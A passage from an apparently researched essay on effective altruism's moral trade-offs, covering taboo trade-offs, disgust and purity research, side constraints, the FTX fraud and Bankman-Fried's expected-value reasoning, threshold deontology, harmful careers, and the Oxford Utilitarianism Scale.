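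Congress has been much more willing to protect donors than to pay them. The Senate passed the Living Donor Protection Act by unanimous consent in early December 2026, according to the PKD Foundation (2026), a charity for people with an inherited kidney disease. The act would stop insurers from penalising donors and protect donors' medical leave. A two-part companion bill was before the House when the National Kidney Foundation (2026) reported on the act's progress. Another proposal, the Living Organ Donor Tax Credit Act, would refund up to $5,000 of a donor's expenses (Niskanen Center, *Saving Lives and Money by Incentivizing Living Organ Donation*). The End Kidney Deaths Act has 30 Democratic and 18 Republican sponsors, but LegiScan's *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025) lists no action since the House sent it to two committees in April 2025. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before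 the session ends in early January.

### Taboo trade-offs

Campaigners who quote a price for a kidney provoke a reaction that the psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied since the 1990s. He calls trading something sacred for something ordinary, usually money, a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two sacred things a tragic trade-off.

In an experiment published by Tetlock and colleagues in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator called Robert. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or use the money for other needs such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In another, he had to choose between Johnny and a second child who also needed a liver. When Robert was choosing between two children, people thought better of him if he agonised for a long time. When he was choosing between Johnny and the money, they thought worse of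 him the longer he took, even if he finally saved Johnny, apparently because they felt he should not have needed to think about it.

GiveWell's staff openly and routinely make the kind of comparison people disliked in Robert. But his choice was taboo partly because of how it was described. Equipment and good doctors also save children, and if the story had named one of those children, the same decision would have been tragic instead. An effective altruist can fairly complain that people condemn the comparison only because they can't see who the other option would help.

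Money can also make a sacred conflict worse. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about compromises over land and other issues that many of them held sacred. Adding a payment should improve a deal in a welfare calculation, but it made the people who held the issues sacred angrier and more supportive of violence. A concession with no material value, in which the other side gave up something sacred of its own, had the opposite effect.

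Still, many people who call something priceless don't mean it quite literally. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people who said they would never sacrifice a value were often willing to if the loss was small or improbable. The people who switched in Elias and colleagues' study suggest the same, although the 21 per cent who held firm suggest that some people do mean it.

### A separate domain, or harm by another name?

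Whether purity objections can be translated into claims about welfare depends partly on what people are thinking when they make them. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told 360 people in Brazil and the United States several stories about offensive acts that hurt no one. In one story a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, and in another a woman cuts up an old flag to clean her bathroom. Students at elite universities mostly found the acts distasteful but not wrong. Many poorer respondents thought them wrong even when they agreed that nobody was harmed, and people's feelings about the acts predicted their judgments better than their beliefs about harm did. Haidt and Jesse Graham later listed purity as one of the separate foundations of morality.

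Kurt Gray and colleagues doubt that people ever see a wrong as truly victimless. In experiments published in 2014, Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward found that people tended to automatically see victims in acts the researchers had chosen for having none. In 2015, Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued that the purity stories in earlier studies were much stranger and less serious than the harm stories, so the studies may have measured reactions to weirdness. A later review by Gray's group found about nine meanings of "purity" in the literature, from respecting God to not eating disgusting things.

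The best evidence that purity judgments aren't only about harm comes from a 2011 study by Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe. They found that people treat ignorance as a better excuse for poisoning someone than for sleeping with a sibling. If people condemned incest only because they saw harm in it, it isn't clear why ignorance would excuse it less.

Gray's criticism of the measures seems convincing, and it is another reason for caution about the low purity scores that Law and colleagues found among effective altruists. His broader theory would help welfarists less than it appears to. If someone objects to organ sales because she thinks they coarsen a society, a welfarist can investigate whether they do. But if the harm she sees is to the donor's soul or to God's honour, a survey couldn't measure it, even if we call it harm.

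### Should anyone trust disgust?

Leon Kass, who later chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, gave the best-known defence of disgust in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He conceded that "revulsion is not an argument", but thought that in some cases it expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. He asked whether anyone could give an argument against eating human flesh, or against father-daughter incest, that is as compelling as the horror these things inspire. Kass had taken a similar approach to the sale of organs in 1992.

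Kass is right that people can be surer of a judgment than of any theory that might support it. But many people were once just as sure that marriage between black and white Americans was revolting. He needs some way to tell wise revulsion from unwise revulsion other than the strength of the feeling.

Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene go further and argue that such reactions can be explained without supposing that they are true. In 2001 Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they thought about moral dilemmas. Up-close cases, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, engaged areas associated with emotion more than cases in which someone only has to pull a lever. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer proposed that we have an instinctive horror of pushing but not of pulling levers because our ancestors lived in small groups where people could kill each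 other only at close quarters. He argued that how long a method of killing has existed makes no moral difference, so the horror isn't evidence that pushing is worse.

One can easily explain disgust in a similar way. Corpses, blood and rotting meat carry disease, and people who recoiled from them were more likely to survive. If that is why we shudder at a skull used as an ashtray, our reaction is evidence about infection, not about right and wrong.

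The philosopher Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that an evolutionary origin isn't enough to discredit a judgment, because the judgments that favour consequentialism presumably have one too. The involvement of emotion isn't enough either, unless we already know that emotion misleads us here. He took the best version of the argument to be that some intuitions respond to morally irrelevant factors, such as whether a killing is up close. But he argued that we can't learn from brain scans which factors are irrelevant. We have to decide that by moral judgment alone, and once we have, the scans add nothing.

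Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek answered the point about origins in 2012. They argued that evolution would hardly have favoured concern for the good of everyone, strangers included, so an evolutionary explanation discredits loyalty to kin but not that principle. This may protect impartiality, but it does less to protect welfarism, as the philosopher Guy Kahane has argued, because natural selection would certainly have produced creatures that think pain is bad.

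Berker's main point is even stronger against the debunking of purity than against the debunking of trolley cases. Many people will agree on reflection that it makes no difference whether a killer uses his hands or a lever, but a believer in purity thinks it does matter whether meat is human. To undermine her judgments by her own standards, a critic would have to show that they vary with something she also regards as irrelevant, such as a bad smell in the room. Some early experiments appeared to find this, but when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the evidence in 2015, the effect was small, and it vanished once they corrected for unpublished null results.

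Greene later took a more modest position. In 2014 he argued that gut reactions work like the automatic settings on a camera, and that we should distrust them on problems that neither we, our culture nor our evolutionary ancestors have experienced. Kidney transplants fit that description, since the first successful one took place in 1954. That seems a good reason not to let disgust decide whether to pay donors, particularly when thousands of people die waiting for a kidney, but it isn't a reason to think that adding up welfare captures everything that matters.

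### Giving to God

Religious giving raises the question in its most ordinary form, because it involves no disgust. Liberman (2017), in *Effective altruism and Christianity*, argues that Christians' own standards require them to give radically to relieve the suffering of the poor, and that most Christian giving does this inefficiently. She and effective altruists could work together on that. But, as MacAskill explains in his summary of her essay, Christians also highly value supporting their local church, worshipping God together and spreading the faith.

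A welfarist can count some of this. Churches comfort lonely people, and a donor who believes evangelism brings people eternal happiness could count it as an infinite benefit. That benefit would outweigh all others, as tiny chances of vast benefits threatened to do for longtermists. But believers don't worship for the benefit of the congregation, and on most Christian accounts God gains no wellbeing from it, so a welfarist calculation gives no weight to their reason for worshipping.

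In the Gospels, a woman pours perfume worth three hundred denarii, about a year's wages for a labourer, over Jesus. Some onlookers object that she could have sold it and given the money to the poor. Jesus defends her and says they can help the poor whenever they like. An effective altruist would have to side with the objectors, at least about the perfume. Christians have also made the objectors' argument. In the fourth century John Chrysostom asked what use it was to load Christ's table with golden cups while Christ himself, in the person of the poor, was dying of hunger. He told his congregation to feed the hungry first and decorate the altar with what was left.

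Roser (2022), in *Effective altruism as Egyptian gold for Christians*, is closer to Chrysostom. He doesn't think Christianity can accept all the movement's commitments without limit, but he thinks Christians as they actually behave should care more about results. The conflict is sharpest for a believer who already tithes, since her tenth could go to a malaria charity instead. Effective altruism allows a second tenth, and a Christian who believes she owes the first to God would not be free to redirect it. Someone who gives the church only what is left after her other spending has less reason to treat the amount as sacred.

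Some Christians also complain that the movement's arithmetic treats people as a mass to be weighed, when each is made in the image of God. Conservative critics have taken up a similar theme. *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026), a column for the website Townhall, includes human dignity among its subjects. Kant held that whatever has a price can be replaced by something of equal value, whereas a person has dignity and can't be replaced. That is a strong objection to anyone who thinks the two children who live fully make up for the one who dies. But it doesn't settle which child a donor with $5,000 should save, and she may feel the loss of the others as keenly as her critics do.

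Appeals to dignity can also work against the person they are supposed to protect. Roth describes a French dwarf who earned his living by letting people throw him for sport. Some French towns banned the practice, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the bans as a defence of human dignity. He complained to the United Nations that there was no work for dwarves in France and that dignity consisted in having a job. The committee that heard the case sided with France.

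## Can the weighting justify harmful means?

Suppose a thief takes $5,000 from someone who earns $50,000 a year and gives it to a malaria charity. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, the victim loses about 0.15 units on GiveWell's scale. The charity saves on average one young child, whose life counts as 127 units. The benefit is more than 800 times the loss, so if nothing else counts, the theft is a very good act.

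The objection to effective altruism is that it treats a harm as one more negative term in a sum of gains and losses, with no special status because somebody inflicted it, so a large enough benefit will always outweigh it. Giving deliberate harm more weight only raises the benefit needed to justify it. Even if the victim's loss counted a hundredfold, the child's life would still count for eight times as much. Utilitarians will want to include other harms, such as the victim's distress, the chance of prison and the damage to everybody's trust if people steal for charity. Including them may well reverse the answer. But they are weighed in the same sum, and a thief who is sure that nobody will ever notice can estimate most of them at close to zero.

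Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, lists seven criticisms of effective altruism that grew louder after FTX failed. The first is that the movement relies on a narrow utilitarianism, which encourages people to pursue good ends by "potentially harmful or corrupting means". Carmichael also notes that effective altruists recognise limits such as "do no harm". The dispute is over where those limits come from and how strong they are.

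### Jim and the twenty prisoners

Bernard Williams posed a well-known test of this reasoning in 1973. Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, wanders into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers to discourage protest. Their captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one villager himself. If he accepts, the other nineteen go free, and if he declines, the soldiers shoot all twenty.

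Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about what Jim should do, but objected that the utilitarian finds the answer obvious. If only the total outcome counts, a killing by Jim is the same as a killing by the soldiers, and Jim's horror of killing is only an unpleasant feeling to weigh against nineteen lives. Williams believed that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what we fail to stop others doing, and a sum of outcomes leaves this out.

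Jim's act is less troubling than the thief's, because the villager he shoots would have died anyway and the prisoners are begging him to accept. The thief makes his victim worse off than the victim would otherwise have been. Weighing gains against losses favours both acts, because the gains are larger.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick coined the term "side constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He saw that someone could take rights seriously and still aim to minimise the total number of violations. If a mob will kill and burn its way through part of a town unless the authorities punish an innocent man, someone with this aim would punish him, because the mob would violate more rights. A side constraint forbids punishing him, because it limits what a person may do to others rather than setting a goal to maximise. Nozick's reason was that society is made up of separate people,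 so the lives saved by punishing the man do not compensate him.

Nozick also concluded that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour, a conclusion few critics of effective altruism would accept. A tax takes money from a person on $50,000 a year without her individual consent, and it too can pay for bednets. So anyone who condemns the thief but supports foreign aid needs a narrower principle than a ban on making one person pay for another's benefit. The better objection is probably that the thief acts in secret and on his own authority, whereas a taxpayer knows the rules in advance, can vote to change them and pays alongside everybody else.

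Hardly anyone in the movement proposes to rob people. Someone who trusts a calculation of total benefits and harms is more likely to do harm unintentionally than deliberately, because her estimate leaves out the victims or because she gambles with their property.

### People missing from the estimate

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, argues in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024) that charity evaluators tell donors how many lives they will save but say far too little about the people whom aid hurts. He made a related case in *Poverty Is No Pond* (2011). The rescuer in Peter Singer's drowning-child example can see that the child is out of the water and that nobody else has drowned, but a donor to a foreign programme can't see whether it drew nurses away from a public clinic, gave an armed group something to steal or helped a bad government stay in power.

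Leaving these people out is partly an arithmetic mistake, and effective altruists should correct it by their own standards. If $1 million spent on bednets saves 200 children and the side effects kill ten other people, the cost per net life saved rises from $5,000 to about $5,260. GiveWell has looked into some of these effects. In 2015, after newspapers reported that villagers were fishing with mosquito nets, it concluded that the problem was unlikely to come close to cancelling the benefit. Governments and older charities also cause such side effects, and most publish far less about how they weigh them.

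But ten people are still dead, and correcting the price treats them as an expense. Wenar's test is to tell someone very dear to you that your decision may hurt some strangers, and see whether you can honestly say you would go ahead even if she were one of them. A health minister could pass this test when approving a vaccine that has rare fatal reactions, because the vaccine improves the dear person's own chances. The test is much harder to pass when the harm falls on people who never stood to gain, such as a family living by a lake that other people's nets have emptied of fish, but a total of benefits and harms doesn't show this difference.

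### Double or nothing

An altruist has some reason to take bigger risks with money than a person saving for retirement. A second million dollars benefits its owner much less than the first, but a charity that saves a life for every $5,000 can save as many people with the second million as with the first. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, carried this reasoning far. *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, quotes a Twitter thread in which he put spending on the world's problems in the trillions of dollars and wrote that, against that background, there was "essentially no risk aversion on the scale of thousands or millions".

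In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, with some caveats about whether the second world would add value, and he was still willing when Cowen asked about playing repeatedly. Each flip multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. If the world starts with a value of 1, the game goes as follows.

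| Flips | Chance that anything is left | Value if it is | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

Before every flip, playing on has a higher expected value than stopping, so someone who follows expected value never chooses to stop. But the chance of surviving roughly halves with each flip and falls to zero over an endless game. On average, the game ends at about the second flip. The expected value keeps rising only because the prize grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks, which is the pattern behind the worry about fanaticism.

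A gambler who wants her money to grow over many rounds stakes only part of it each time. If she wins an even-money bet 51 per cent of the time, her money grows fastest when she stakes 2 per cent of it each round, according to a formula that John Kelly published in 1956. If she regularly stakes more than about 4 per cent, she will almost certainly go broke in the long run, even though the odds favour her.

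Risk neutrality also assumes that the last dollar does as much good as the first. That is roughly true of bednets, but much less so in a small field where one funder pays for much of the work and can bring down dozens of organisations by failing. It assumes too that the gambler risks only her own money. If she loses other people's savings, she leaves the world worse off than before.

### FTX

Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017 and FTX, an exchange open to the public, in 2019. According to Carmichael, MacAskill had advised him as a young man that he might do more good by earning a lot in finance and giving it away than by working for a charity. By June 2022 he had signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give most of one's wealth to charity, and $16.5 billion from FTX sources was set aside for the movement's causes. That September, a critic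 writing under the name Sven Rone warned that the movement relied too heavily on him and that any scandal around him would damage it.

FTX's terms promised customers that it would not lend out the digital assets in their accounts. But according to Judge Parker (2026) in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, two of the founders wrote code that gave Alameda a $65 billion line of credit at FTX, and some customers' deposits went straight into Alameda's bank account. Bankman-Fried used the money for investments, Alameda's losses, political donations and property. When cryptocurrency prices crashed, Alameda's net worth fell from over $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022, and lenders called in their loans. In early November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX went bankrupt within days. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according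 to Neumeister (2026) in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*.

Caroline Ellison, Bankman-Fried's ex-girlfriend and the former head of Alameda, testified against him under a cooperation agreement. InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like 'don't lie'* reports her testimony that he called himself a utilitarian and believed that utilitarian justifications of rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not work. She said the only moral rule that mattered to him was to maximise utility. *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says* (Katersky, 2023) quotes her saying that this made her more willing to lie and steal over time. She also recalled him saying that he would happily flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good.

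In November 2023 a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. The following March, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. At the sentencing, Kaplan described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life", according to Blockworks' *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence*.

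On appeal, Bankman-Fried mainly argued that his investments were sound, that customers would eventually have got their money back, and that Kaplan should have let him show the jury this. The appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. Parker wrote that Bankman-Fried defrauded the customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it. The court also approved Kaplan's instruction to the jury that "no amount of honest belief" that the victims would benefit could excuse the deceit. Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week (ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and the forfeiture (Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* gives his grounds).

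The law works like a side constraint here, because it treats taking customers' deposits as wrong even if the bet succeeds. A utilitarian can defend such a law, because nobody would deposit savings with an exchange that was free to gamble with them. But someone who judges acts only by the sum of their benefits and harms has no reason of her own to obey it when she feels sure that the bet is good and that no one will find out.

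### How far is the doctrine to blame?

Prosecutors argued in their memorandum that Bankman-Fried's beliefs about altruism, utilitarianism and expected value might lead him to commit fraud again. According to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024), when his lawyer told the court that he made decisions "with math in his head" and without malice, the prosecutor Nicolas Roos answered that Bankman-Fried would in that case do it again whenever the mathematics seemed to justify it.

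The same memorandum contains plenty of evidence that Bankman-Fried acted out of ordinary self-interest, including an expensive penthouse, a private jet, millions of dollars in gifts to his parents and a basketball arena named after his company. Even his charity used customers' money, which passed through Alameda to the FTX Foundation and to his brother's pandemic-prevention group. Kaplan rejected the claim that Bankman-Fried had acted from altruism and said that he wanted political influence, according to Fortune (2024). Days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried told the journalist Kelsey Piper that his public line against doing unethical things for the greater good had been a "PR" answer, and that his talk of ethics was mostly a "front". That could mean that he never cared about doing good, or that he cared about it and thought that anything was allowed in its service. The doctrine seems to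 be at fault only in the second case.

People can also commit fraud without a philosophy to justify it. The prosecutors mention that Bernard Madoff, who ran a notorious investment fraud, paid for employees' honeymoons and helped one of them adopt a child. One man's case can't show whether effective altruism makes fraud more likely. That would require comparing its rich supporters with other young founders in a barely regulated industry.

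The case is better evidence that the question does come up in practice. In November 2022 MacAskill wrote that other people's worries about the misuse of the movement's ideas had once "seemed speculative and unlikely" to him, and added, "I was probably wrong." Ellison's testimony also suggests that Bankman-Fried knew the standard utilitarian defence of honesty and had rejected it. He may have judged that defence badly, so it deserves a separate test.

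### Rules for biased minds

The constraints clause in Pummer and MacAskill's definition already rules out Bankman-Fried's conduct, since any sensible list of constraints prohibits fraud. This fairly answers the claim that the movement's principles permit what he did. But the clause does not follow from the weighting of benefits. An effective altruist has to take it from some other moral view, and for a person who has no other moral view, nothing in the weighting rules out fraud.

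Some utilitarians try to derive moral rules from the weighing of benefits and harms itself. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare, who taught Singer at Oxford, imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no selfish bias, who could work out the best act in every situation. Humans lack enough time and information to do this, and they easily persuade themselves that what suits them is best for everyone. Hare concluded that we should choose fairly simple principles in calm moments, then train ourselves to keep them so thoroughly that breaking one feels terrible.

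Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the dangers of AI, argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that our ancestors gained by seizing power, and were more convincing when they sincerely believed they were acting for the good of the tribe. A person should therefore distrust his own certainty that the greater good requires him to cheat. Yudkowsky applied this even to the bystander on the bridge. The puzzle assumes we are certain that only pushing him will save the others, and Yudkowsky replied, "I can't occupy the epistemic state you want me to imagine." He accepted that artificial minds without this bias toward self-serving beliefs would be right to kill one person to save the others.

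This is a good explanation of what may have gone wrong at FTX, where a man who stood to gain a great deal concluded that his actions would also benefit the world. It also explains why a utilitarian should keep her promises when breaking them looks slightly better. It is less clear how well the explanation holds up when the numbers are very large. Suppose that people who are convinced a fraud would do enormous good are right one time in a hundred, and that each mistake does as much harm as 1,000 deaths. The 99 mistakes then do as much harm as 99,000 deaths, so the rule against fraud does more good only if the one success saves fewer than 99,000 lives. On the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's three estimates, stealing $1 million for AI safety would save a million lives in expectation.

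Yudkowsky's reasoning suggests that the more tempting an estimated benefit is, the more likely it is to be a product of self-deception. If our trust in an estimate falls as fast as the estimated benefit rises, no benefit is large enough to justify harm. But an honest donor who prefers AI safety to bednets relies on the same enormous numbers, and her career or reputation may also depend on them. To use this argument only against harm, she would need to show that bias distorts calculations in favour of harm much more than it distorts hers. That is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured it.

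Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, published *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* in September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed. He argued that anyone who maximizes one thing will shortchange everything else, and that this is especially dangerous when nobody is sure what the one thing should be. He thought the movement had mostly avoided trouble because its members were too sensible to follow their slogan literally, and he urged them to keep adding "pluralism and moderation". This advice seems wise, and the timing makes it more impressive. It is also close to a concession, because a moderate person stops trying to do the most good at some point, and she can't use the idea of doing the most good to decide where to stop.

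### How large a number breaks a rule?

Few people believe a constraint can never give way. Nozick said he hoped to avoid the question of whether one might violate rights to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Most of us would lie to a murderer, and many would let a government imprison one innocent man to stop a nuclear war. Threshold deontologists hold that a constraint applies until enough is at stake and then yields.

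The legal philosopher Larry Alexander asked defenders of a threshold where it lies. If it takes a million lives to justify killing an innocent person, then killing him to save 999,999 is murder, but it becomes permissible once one more person is in danger. Defenders can reply that the line is blurred, like many sensible lines, such as the one between child and adult.

Longtermist numbers cause more trouble than blurring. If the threshold is a million lives, stealing $1 million is permissible on the restricted estimate of a dollar a life. With 10¹⁸ future people, stealing $100 from a stranger's wallet is enough to meet the threshold. If each additional dollar did as much good as the first, the $8 billion that FTX's customers lost would have been worth 8 billion lives even on the restricted estimate, about as many as are alive today.

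In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill deny that their view justifies atrocities. They ask whether the French Revolution's long-run benefits, if it had any, would justify the guillotine, and give two reasons why they would not. First, a near-absolute ban is much more plausible for constraints as serious as the one against such killing, and expected good alone is not enough to override it. Second, there is almost always another option that does about as much good without breaking the constraint. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

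That second reason covers only cases in which keeping the constraint sacrifices little good, and FTX may not have been one. The exchange earned about a billion dollars a year in honest fees, by Bankman-Fried's account, and he took over $8 billion from its customers. At the paper's exchange rate between dollars and lives, staying honest would have meant giving up billions of expected lives. The objection to the fraud therefore rests almost entirely on the near-absolute ban. The paper's main text allows that torture may always be wrong, but it also treats Kant's refusal to lie, even to save a friend's life, as a well-known embarrassment. Defrauding depositors is worse than that lie but not as bad as torture, and the paper gives no rule for deciding how strictly to prohibit it.

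Most people who accept thresholds have in mind a disaster that is nearly certain, close at hand and impossible to prevent in any other way. If only such a disaster can override a constraint, it remains wrong to take the stranger's wallet or the deposits, because no one could show that this particular money would prevent one. This seems the most defensible version of the footnote. It lets a donor use expected value to decide where her money should go, but not how she may get it. A believer in side constraints can explain that limit by saying that the money belongs to someone, but the weighting provides no reason for it.

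### Exceptions kept secret

A utilitarian who defends rules because people are biased may still allow exceptions for the few who can be trusted with them. Henry Sidgwick accepted this in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought it might be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, because an open exception encourages others to make worse ones. He added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. For example, a country might do best if everybody believed its ban on torture was absolute, while one official who was certain that torture would save a city broke the ban and told nobody.

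Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They argued that if only an act's effects matter, and publicity changes those effects, then publicity can change whether the act is right. The conclusion seems to follow from the premise. Williams called this sort of view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suits an elite that keeps one morality for itself and another for the people it rules.

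A further, practical objection is that a person who makes a secret exception has to trust her own judgment and her ability to avoid getting caught, and self-deception distorts both especially strongly. She also harms everyone who keeps the rules sincerely, since outsiders can't tell them apart from her. Bankman-Fried's remark to Piper about his "PR" answer did this kind of harm to the movement. An effective altruist who now says she would never steal for the greater good is saying what he used to say, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer's position implies that a consistent consequentialist might say it whether or not it was true.

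### The paralysis argument

*The Paralysis Argument* (2021), by Andreas Mogensen and MacAskill, turns the charge against people who believe in constraints. These people usually think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to give someone else a benefit of the same size. A drive to the shops eventually changes who exists and therefore who dies in road accidents.

Suppose that your trip eventually causes a million such deaths and prevents a million others. In an ordinary sum, these cancel out. If causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, the trip is as bad as failing to prevent a million deaths, and you should stay at home. The same goes for almost anything else you might do, so anyone who weighs deaths this way should do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill suggest that the most promising way to avoid this conclusion is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty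 to benefit the long-run future.

The natural reply is that nobody can foresee any of these victims. Before you set off, your trip is as likely to save any given person as to kill her, so nobody has grounds to complain about it. This reply seems right, but it judges people's claims by their prospects, as Curran did in her case against longtermism. Anyone who relies on it has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't also favour the one identified patient over the ten unknown children whom bednets would save.

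A different reply protects the constraints that matter most in the FTX case. The argument is about unintended harms, so it doesn't undermine a ban on deceiving people or spending money they have entrusted to you, since you can go about your daily life without doing either. It does make a strict ban on causing harm as a side effect harder to defend, and Wenar's complaint about aid comes close to assuming such a ban. If a charity did wrong whenever its work led to the death of a stranger who would otherwise have lived, so would a baker or a bus company. His complaint is more convincing as a demand that charities try to identify the people they could foresee harming and consult them.

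### Harmful jobs for good ends

Alongside Jim, Williams described George, a newly qualified chemist with small children and poor health who is struggling to find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue it with more zeal. If only the sum of benefits matters, George should accept, since he would feed his family and slow the research. Williams thought he would be right to refuse, because George's convictions are what his life is about, and deciding by the sum would require him to treat them as a minor loss.

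The colleague's point about the other man matters a great deal to people who take well-paid jobs to give the money away, and MacAskill defended a version of it in a 2014 paper on career choice. Suppose that a career in tobacco marketing leads to twenty deaths, that the next-best applicant would have caused nineteen, and that you give $1.5 million of your pay to a malaria charity. Your choice adds one death and prevents 300. Someone who believes in side constraints will answer that you still helped to cause twenty deaths, and that a hired killer could make the same defense if his client would otherwise have hired someone else.

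At 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation they founded, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd advise that taking a seriously harmful job for the sake of the good it allows is a mistake in the vast majority of cases. Some of their reasons are about consequences, such as the effect of the work on a person's character and reputation. But they don't rely only on adding up benefits and harms, because they also give weight to the possibility that doing harm is simply wrong. Like the footnote on atrocities, the advice is easy to follow because honest alternatives usually exist. Greaves and MacAskill similarly say that choosing a career to benefit the far future does not require anyone to break a serious constraint.

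Jobs at AI companies test that claim. 80,000 Hours has recommended some safety work at the leading companies, although it thinks those companies may help to cause the catastrophe their safety staff are trying to prevent. It has also published anonymous answers from specialists, who disagreed about whether people who worry about AI should take jobs that make the technology more capable. The most common argument in that debate is close to the one George's colleague made, that if careful people stay away, careless people will do the work. The argument is stronger than it was in the weapons laboratory if a careful employee can change what her company does, and weaker if she mainly makes it look responsible. She has to estimate both effects herself while drawing a large salary, so Yudkowsky's warning about convenient conclusions applies to her too.

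## How do other people judge those who weigh this way?

Critics of effective altruism often suspect that people who care about everyone equally will end up willing to harm any of them. Psychologists have tested the psychological part of this claim, and have also studied how people react to someone who helps a stranger instead of a relative.

### Are equal concern and ruthlessness linked?

Most of the early evidence on utilitarian thinking came from trolley cases. Researchers classed people who would push a bystander off the bridge as utilitarians and found that they scored higher than others on measures of psychopathy, which is odd for a theory built on concern for everyone. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argued that trolley cases test only attitudes to instrumental harm and leave out impartial beneficence, the equal concern for everyone that makes someone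 a utilitarian.

Kahane and colleagues built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure both attitudes. They started with 94 statements and asked eleven moral philosophers, including Peter Singer and some opponents of utilitarianism, how well each statement distinguished utilitarians from other people. They then gave 77 statements to 960 people online, who rated their agreement from 1 to 7. They found four groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, kept two of the groups, and cut these to nine statements in total.

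Five statements measure impartial beneficence. People who score high think, for example, that one must give up a leg if nothing else will save another person's life, and that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when an effective charity could use it. Only one of the five is about favouring those close to us, so a high score reflects willingness to make sacrifices more than impartiality between a daughter and a stranger. The four statements on instrumental harm cover torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds, using political oppression for a short time for the general good, and harming innocent people when this saves or helps more people.

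One of the discarded groups concerned lying and breaking promises, so the scale doesn't cover deception, the main wrong in the FTX case. Kahane and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who accepted sacrifices in trolley cases were no more likely than others to approve of lies that did more good.

In the first sample, the correlation between the two attitudes was 0.04 (0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect match). In a second sample of 282 people it was 0.14, so one attitude accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. The two attitudes were also associated with different traits.

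| Correlation in the second sample | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Identification with all humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Psychopathic traits | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Share of an imaginary $100 bonus given to charity | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Religiosity | 0.15 | −0.06 |

Correlations below about 0.12 cannot be distinguished from zero in a sample of this size. Ordinary people who care about strangers therefore seem to be kinder than average but hardly more willing to sacrifice anyone.

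People who score high on impartial beneficence may be slightly more willing to accept instrumental harm, though. In the second sample, the researchers classed 117 people as high on impartial beneficence, and 50 of them (43 per cent) were also high on instrumental harm, compared with 28 per cent of the other 165. People who scored higher on impartial beneficence also found sacrifices in trolley-style cases somewhat less wrong, which puzzled the researchers because their earlier study had found no such link. Researchers have since adapted the scale into other languages, and *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* also treats the two attitudes as separately measurable.

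### Philosophers and effective altruists

The two attitudes were much more closely correlated among 81 moral philosophers, more than half of them graduate students. The correlation was 0.75, so differences in one attitude accounted for over half the variation in the other. Recruitment may partly explain this. Kahane and colleagues invited people from the Centre for Effective Altruism and a conservative bioethics centre, among other places, and recruiting from opposite camps raises a correlation by bringing in many people who score high on both attitudes and many who score low on both.

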